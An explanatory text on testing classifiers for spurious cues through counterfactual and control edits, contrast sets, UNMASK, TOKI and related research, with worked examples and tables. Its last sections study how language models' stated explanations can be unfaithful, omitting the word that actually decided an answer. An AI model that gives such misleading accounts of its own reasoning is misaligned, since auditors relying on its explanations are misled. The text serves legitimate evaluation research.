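### Two edits and a control

To test a cue that an explanation highlights, the reviewer can proceed as follows:

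1. Write down the cue and the class that it seems to favour.
2. Predict how the classifier's answer will change when the cue changes.
3. Edit the cue and nothing else.
4. Make a separate control edit that alters just as much of the input but leaves the cue alone.
5. Run the classifier on the original and both edited versions, repeat this for many inputs, and count the changed predictions for each kind of edit.

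The control shows how often an arbitrary edit of that size changes the classifier's answer. DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches 1,000 times for this purpose.

Suppose a film review classifier was trained on data in which horror films got mostly bad reviews. It labels "This horror film bored me from start to finish" negative, and LIME gives most of the weight to "horror". Someone checking the classifier can test this explanation by changing the word "horror" while keeping the review negative, or by making the review positive while keeping the word.

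| Version of the review | Correct label | Prediction if the classifier uses the genre | Prediction if it uses the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| This horror film bored me from start to finish | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Cue changed: this **romantic** film bored me from start to finish | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Label changed: this horror film **gripped** me from start to finish | Positive | Negative | Positive |
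| Control: this horror film bored me from start to **end** | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Both kinds of classifier are right about the original review, so only the edits distinguish them.

Suppose the reviewer makes the cue edit and the control edit in each of 200 negative horror reviews. The prediction changes for 48 reviews after the cue edit and for 10 after the control edit, with 6 reviews in both counts. So only the cue edit changes the prediction for 42 reviews, and only the control edit does for 4. If the cue had no more influence than the control words, these 46 reviews should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 42 to 4 would then occur less than once in a million tries.

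Counting changed predictions can miss a cue that the classifier uses alongside better evidence. Suppose "horror" adds −2 to the score, "bored" adds −3 and "gripped" adds +3, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the total is above zero. The original review scores −5, the romantic version −3 and the gripping version +1, so the classifier gets all three right. But "horror" still lowers the score, and with a milder compliment worth +1 in place of "gripped", the review would score −1 and be wrongly classified as negative. The reviewer should record the change in the score as well as the predicted class.

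### Changing the correct label

An edit that changes the correct label can expose a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue even if the editor doesn't know the cue. The edit leaves any spurious cues from the original in place, so a classifier that follows one will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied this idea to ten language datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, made small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. They worked without consulting a model, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's weaknesses. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

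They tested each dataset with a model at or near the best of its time. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Here are the results for six. Consistency is the share of contrast sets for which the model got the original and every edited version right.

| Dataset and task | Original test examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
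| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: what does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| DROP: questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The UD English result is the clearest. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. Each contrast set had one edited sentence, and the edit always changed the correct attachment. If only two attachments were plausible, the published figures imply that the parser gave the same answer to both versions about 76% of the time. It seems to have relied mainly on the words before the phrase, although a parser of this design scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

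The edited examples might be harder than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that other team members had edited. Their accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so a good part of the model's drop there may be due to harder examples.

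A contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot show that there is none, because nobody can write every possible edit. A wrong answer also does not show which cue misled the model.

### Reviews with the opposite verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to revise 2,440 film reviews so that each expressed the opposite opinion, remained coherent and contained no unnecessary changes. In one review the workers changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and in another they raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the original reviews, the revised ones or both.

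| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on the originals did little better than guessing on the revised reviews. Spurious cues could produce this pattern. Suppose "horror" occurs in 60 negative and 40 positive originals. The workers have no reason to remove the word, so it occurs in 40 negative and 60 positive revisions. A classifier trained on the originals learns to count "horror" against a film, and one trained on the revisions learns the opposite. In the combined data, the word occurs equally often in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the combined data were less sensitive to mentions of genre.

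Some of the drop may come from the workers' own habits, however. The network reached 89.1% when trained and tested on revised reviews, compared with 79.3% when trained and tested on originals. The revisions were therefore probably easier to classify, perhaps because the workers chose blunter words. The instruction to change only what was necessary also evidently allowed many different edits. When two workers revised the same review, both edited only about a quarter of the places that either edited.

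BERT lost less accuracy than the recurrent network on edited film reviews. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). BERT's accuracy on this task, however, fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the first sentence.

### Finding a cue and checking that the classifier uses it

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for a spurious cue and the edits that test it. They applied their method, also called UNMASK, to classifiers for natural language inference trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. It works like this:

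1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a program can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
2. The method removes duplicate patterns and repairs faulty rules, which left 172 of the 625 proposals.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that go with one label, provided that the association also holds in a second portion of the data. The researchers kept ten.
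4. A screening step looks at examples whose correct label contradicts the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. GPT-4o gets feedback on rejected edits and tries again.
6. The pattern counts as one that the classifier uses if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

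In the screening step, let $b(x) = 1$ if the pattern is present, $k$ the label that goes with it, $y$ the correct label and $\hat y$ the prediction. The method calculates

$$r_{\text{present}} = \Pr\big[\hat y = k \,\big|\, b(x) = 1,\ y \neq k\big]$$

and checks whether it is higher than the corresponding rate without the pattern. For example, negation goes with contradiction, so the relevant pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions. If the classifier calls 20% of these contradictions and only 8% of comparable pairs without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. This is weaker evidence than an edit because pairs with negations may be harder for other reasons. In the experiment, all ten patterns passed the screening for both classifiers, BERT and the related model RoBERTa, so the edits did all the filtering.

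Those edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 3 means the pattern triples the odds of the label in the data.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability after removal | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
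| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier exploits it. The conclusion is right, but this row supports it only weakly. The probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed, so this pattern probably failed because the drop was not statistically significant. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may have left too few examples to edit. The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

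As the researchers hoped, the method also confirmed no patterns in a test on two collections of film reviews. It proposed words such as "worst" and "brilliant", but removing them had almost no effect on BERT. This shows that the method does not confirm every pattern with a high odds ratio. BERT may still use such words, however. The edits had to preserve the opinion, so a review that lost "awful" would still contain other criticism, possibly a synonym.

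A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had preserved the correct label. If each of the other 6 lowered the label's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the average would fall by 4.8 points, which is more than the threshold of 3. Faulty edits could therefore explain some of the smaller drops in the table, but not the larger ones. Three patterns had no clear effect on RoBERTa, which suggests that faulty edits lowered the average by less than this in practice.

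The researchers also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns involved words for religious, ethnic or other groups, and removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 48 points. The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic, so a large drop shows only that the classifier uses a pattern, and a person still has to decide whether it should.

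The researchers also checked the patterns by retraining. When they adjusted BERT's training on MNLI to reduce its reliance on the confirmed patterns, its accuracy rose from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a poor guide to entailment. On CivilComments, retraining part of the model on data balanced by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%.

### Using explanations to choose the words

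Explanations can show which cues to edit. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduced TOKI, which uses LIME or a similar method to find the words that led to a prediction and checks whether their meanings relate to the predicted class. It flags the prediction if the unrelated words have more total weight than the related ones.

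In one example, a classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review negative, but LIME attributed much of the prediction to the words "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Deleting some of these words changed the prediction to positive, although the review still contained "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review changed that prediction to negative.

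Another edit of the same review complicates the apparent conclusion that the classifier relied on irrelevant words. The researchers replaced ten highlighted words, including those four, with synonyms or near-synonyms, and the classifier still predicted "negative". They took this as evidence that ordinary robustness tests miss the problem. But if the classifier depended on those particular words, replacing them should have mattered too. The replacements may have had similar associations, or the deletions may have disturbed the classifier in some other way. Deleting equally common words that LIME had not highlighted would help decide between these explanations.

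Nguyen Tung and colleagues also used TOKI to search for edits that change a prediction, and compared it with A2T, an existing search method. Both replace words one after another, under similar limits on how far the text may change. A2T chooses replacements by meaning alone, while TOKI also considers how strongly the explanations of training examples associated each word with each class.

| Reviews or messages | TOKI: success rate | TOKI: words changed | A2T: success rate | A2T: words changed |
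|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 80.0% | 7.5 | 65.0% | 9.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 36.2% | 6.0 | 18.7% | 7.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 45.8% | 21.1 | 45.6% | 21.1 |

A2T works as a rough control here, and TOKI's advantage on the two sets of reviews suggests the explanations contained information about what would change the predictions. But both methods sometimes changed the meaning of the text. In one published example, TOKI replaced "depression" with "stressors", and A2T replaced it with "downturn". A search is also weaker evidence than an edit chosen in advance, because it can try many replacements and needs only one to work.

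### Pictures that the classifier gets wrong

Some cues are hard to show by highlighting parts of an image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) studies a classifier that distinguishes growing follicles from early-stage ones in images of rat ovaries. Biologists tell the two apart by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone is enough to classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly. A saliency map would highlight the follicle whether the classifier used its size or its cells.

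Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, finds such cues by editing:

1. An image generator alters a picture until the classifier changes its prediction.
2. A "teacher", who may be a person, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats.

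For instance, if the generator changes the classifier's prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" by editing a copyright tag, the teacher can see that the person is still smiling. The teacher needs to know what a smile looks like but doesn't need to suspect the tag beforehand.

The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy over four groups, with and without the cue in each class.

| Task | Spurious cue | Before | After |
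|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue images | Hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage | Size | 65.9 | 83.9 |

When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the improvement did not come merely from having more pictures. But in most experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. Few developers have such data, and those who do could train the classifier on it directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a test on the squares, which are much easier to judge than tissue.

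The results also depended heavily on the generator. With one alternative generator, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, and with another, accuracy on the cancer images fell to 48.4%. Delzer and Bender's comparison found this method the most consistent, but the comparison is not fully independent evidence because they helped to develop the method.

### When a language model states its reasons

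A language model can classify a text and then explain its answer, but the explanation may be fluent without being faithful. Atanasova and colleagues introduced a common test of faithfulness in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The tester inserts a word into the text, and if the answer changes, the new explanation should mention that word.

Suppose a model labels "The staff answered my question" positive, but the label changes to negative when a tester inserts "eventually". If the model's new explanation is that the customer needed help, it omits the word that changed the label, so the explanation counts as unfaithful under this test. If the label doesn't change, the test provides no evidence about faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

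In the 2023 experiments, between 37% and 59% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset, had at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. These figures are hard to compare between studies because they rise with the number of insertions tried per input. If each insertion has a 3% chance of exposing an unfaithful explanation, 20 independent insertions will expose one for about 46% of inputs. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 insertions per input.

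A model can also pass by repeating the whole input in every explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) addresses this by asking for explanations of five different lengths and measuring how well the mention of an inserted word distinguishes insertions that mattered from those that did not. It also filters out unnatural sentences, since random insertions usually produce them. On this measure and the others in the study, models that were more accurate at the task gave more faithful explanations.

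In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked a model to name the word most important to its answer, replaced that word with a placeholder, and checked in a new session whether the answer changed. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2, the answer changed for only 12% of social media posts in a sentiment task.

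The model scored only 12%, but the maximum was far below 100%. When the researchers tried removing each word in turn from a sample of posts, only 34% of the posts had a word whose removal changed the answer. Training the model on explanations built from these influential words raised its score to 30%. This is a large gain, though the training examples came from the same kind of deletion that the test uses. Doi and colleagues also found that training on one style of explanation improved others, such as rewriting a text to reverse the answer. The models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

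The inserted-word test can wrongly fail an explanation that paraphrases the inserted word. In the first version of the staff example, an explanation that said "the reply was slow" would fail because it does not contain the word "eventually". *Verbosity Tradeoffs* compares word stems, which catches "eventual" but not a paraphrase.

An insertion can also change the predicted label when the model was nearly undecided. If a model is 51% confident that a long complaint is negative and one added adverb lowers this to 49%, most of the evidence is unchanged. An explanation that describes this evidence and omits the adverb may be incomplete, but calling it unfaithful would be harsh.

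A more basic objection is that the test only compares two of the model's outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. In one of its examples, inserting a word hardly changed how much each input word contributed to the model's prediction, but changed their contributions to the explanation more, so the same word can affect the prediction and the explanation differently. A model might mention an inserted word because it is conspicuous, and would then pass the test without showing that the explanation describes how it reached its answer.

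I think the test is still worth running if someone intends to rely on a model's explanations. Explanations that repeatedly omit a word that decided the answer would mislead an auditor, whatever we call the failure. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about the explanations than failing it.

### Side effects, combinations and missing cues

An edit usually changes more than the cue it targets. To remove shared words from a pair of sentences, GPT-4o has to rephrase one of them, which may also alter its length, tone and vocabulary. A control edit accounts for the effect of rephrasing in general, but not for side effects specific to removing the cue. In the film example, changing "horror" to "romantic" makes the review strange if the next sentence mentions a chainsaw.

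Larger edits can make the text more natural. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits by people or programs produce simplistic changes. They generated looser rewrites of reviews, and sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Such rewrites are less useful for testing a particular cue than for training, because any of the differences could have changed the prediction.

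If a classifier can rely on either of two cues, like the pair of header words discussed with the deletion tests, a reviewer who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that it uses neither. She can change cues together, but ten suspected cues give her 45 pairs to test, or 1,013 combinations of two or more. UNMASK usually removes all the confirmed patterns in an example at once, so its figures are upper limits on what each pattern contributes. On CivilComments, removing interjections along with the other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect.

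Finally, editing the input can test only cues that have already been proposed. UNMASK considers only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences of topic and style. It also missed some patterns that it could express. The CivilComments dataset labels mentions of eight groups of people, and UNMASK's patterns covered six of them, leaving out men and women. A simpler search for individual words associated with toxicity found only insults and covered none of the eight. The researchers could count the missing groups only because the dataset included these labels.
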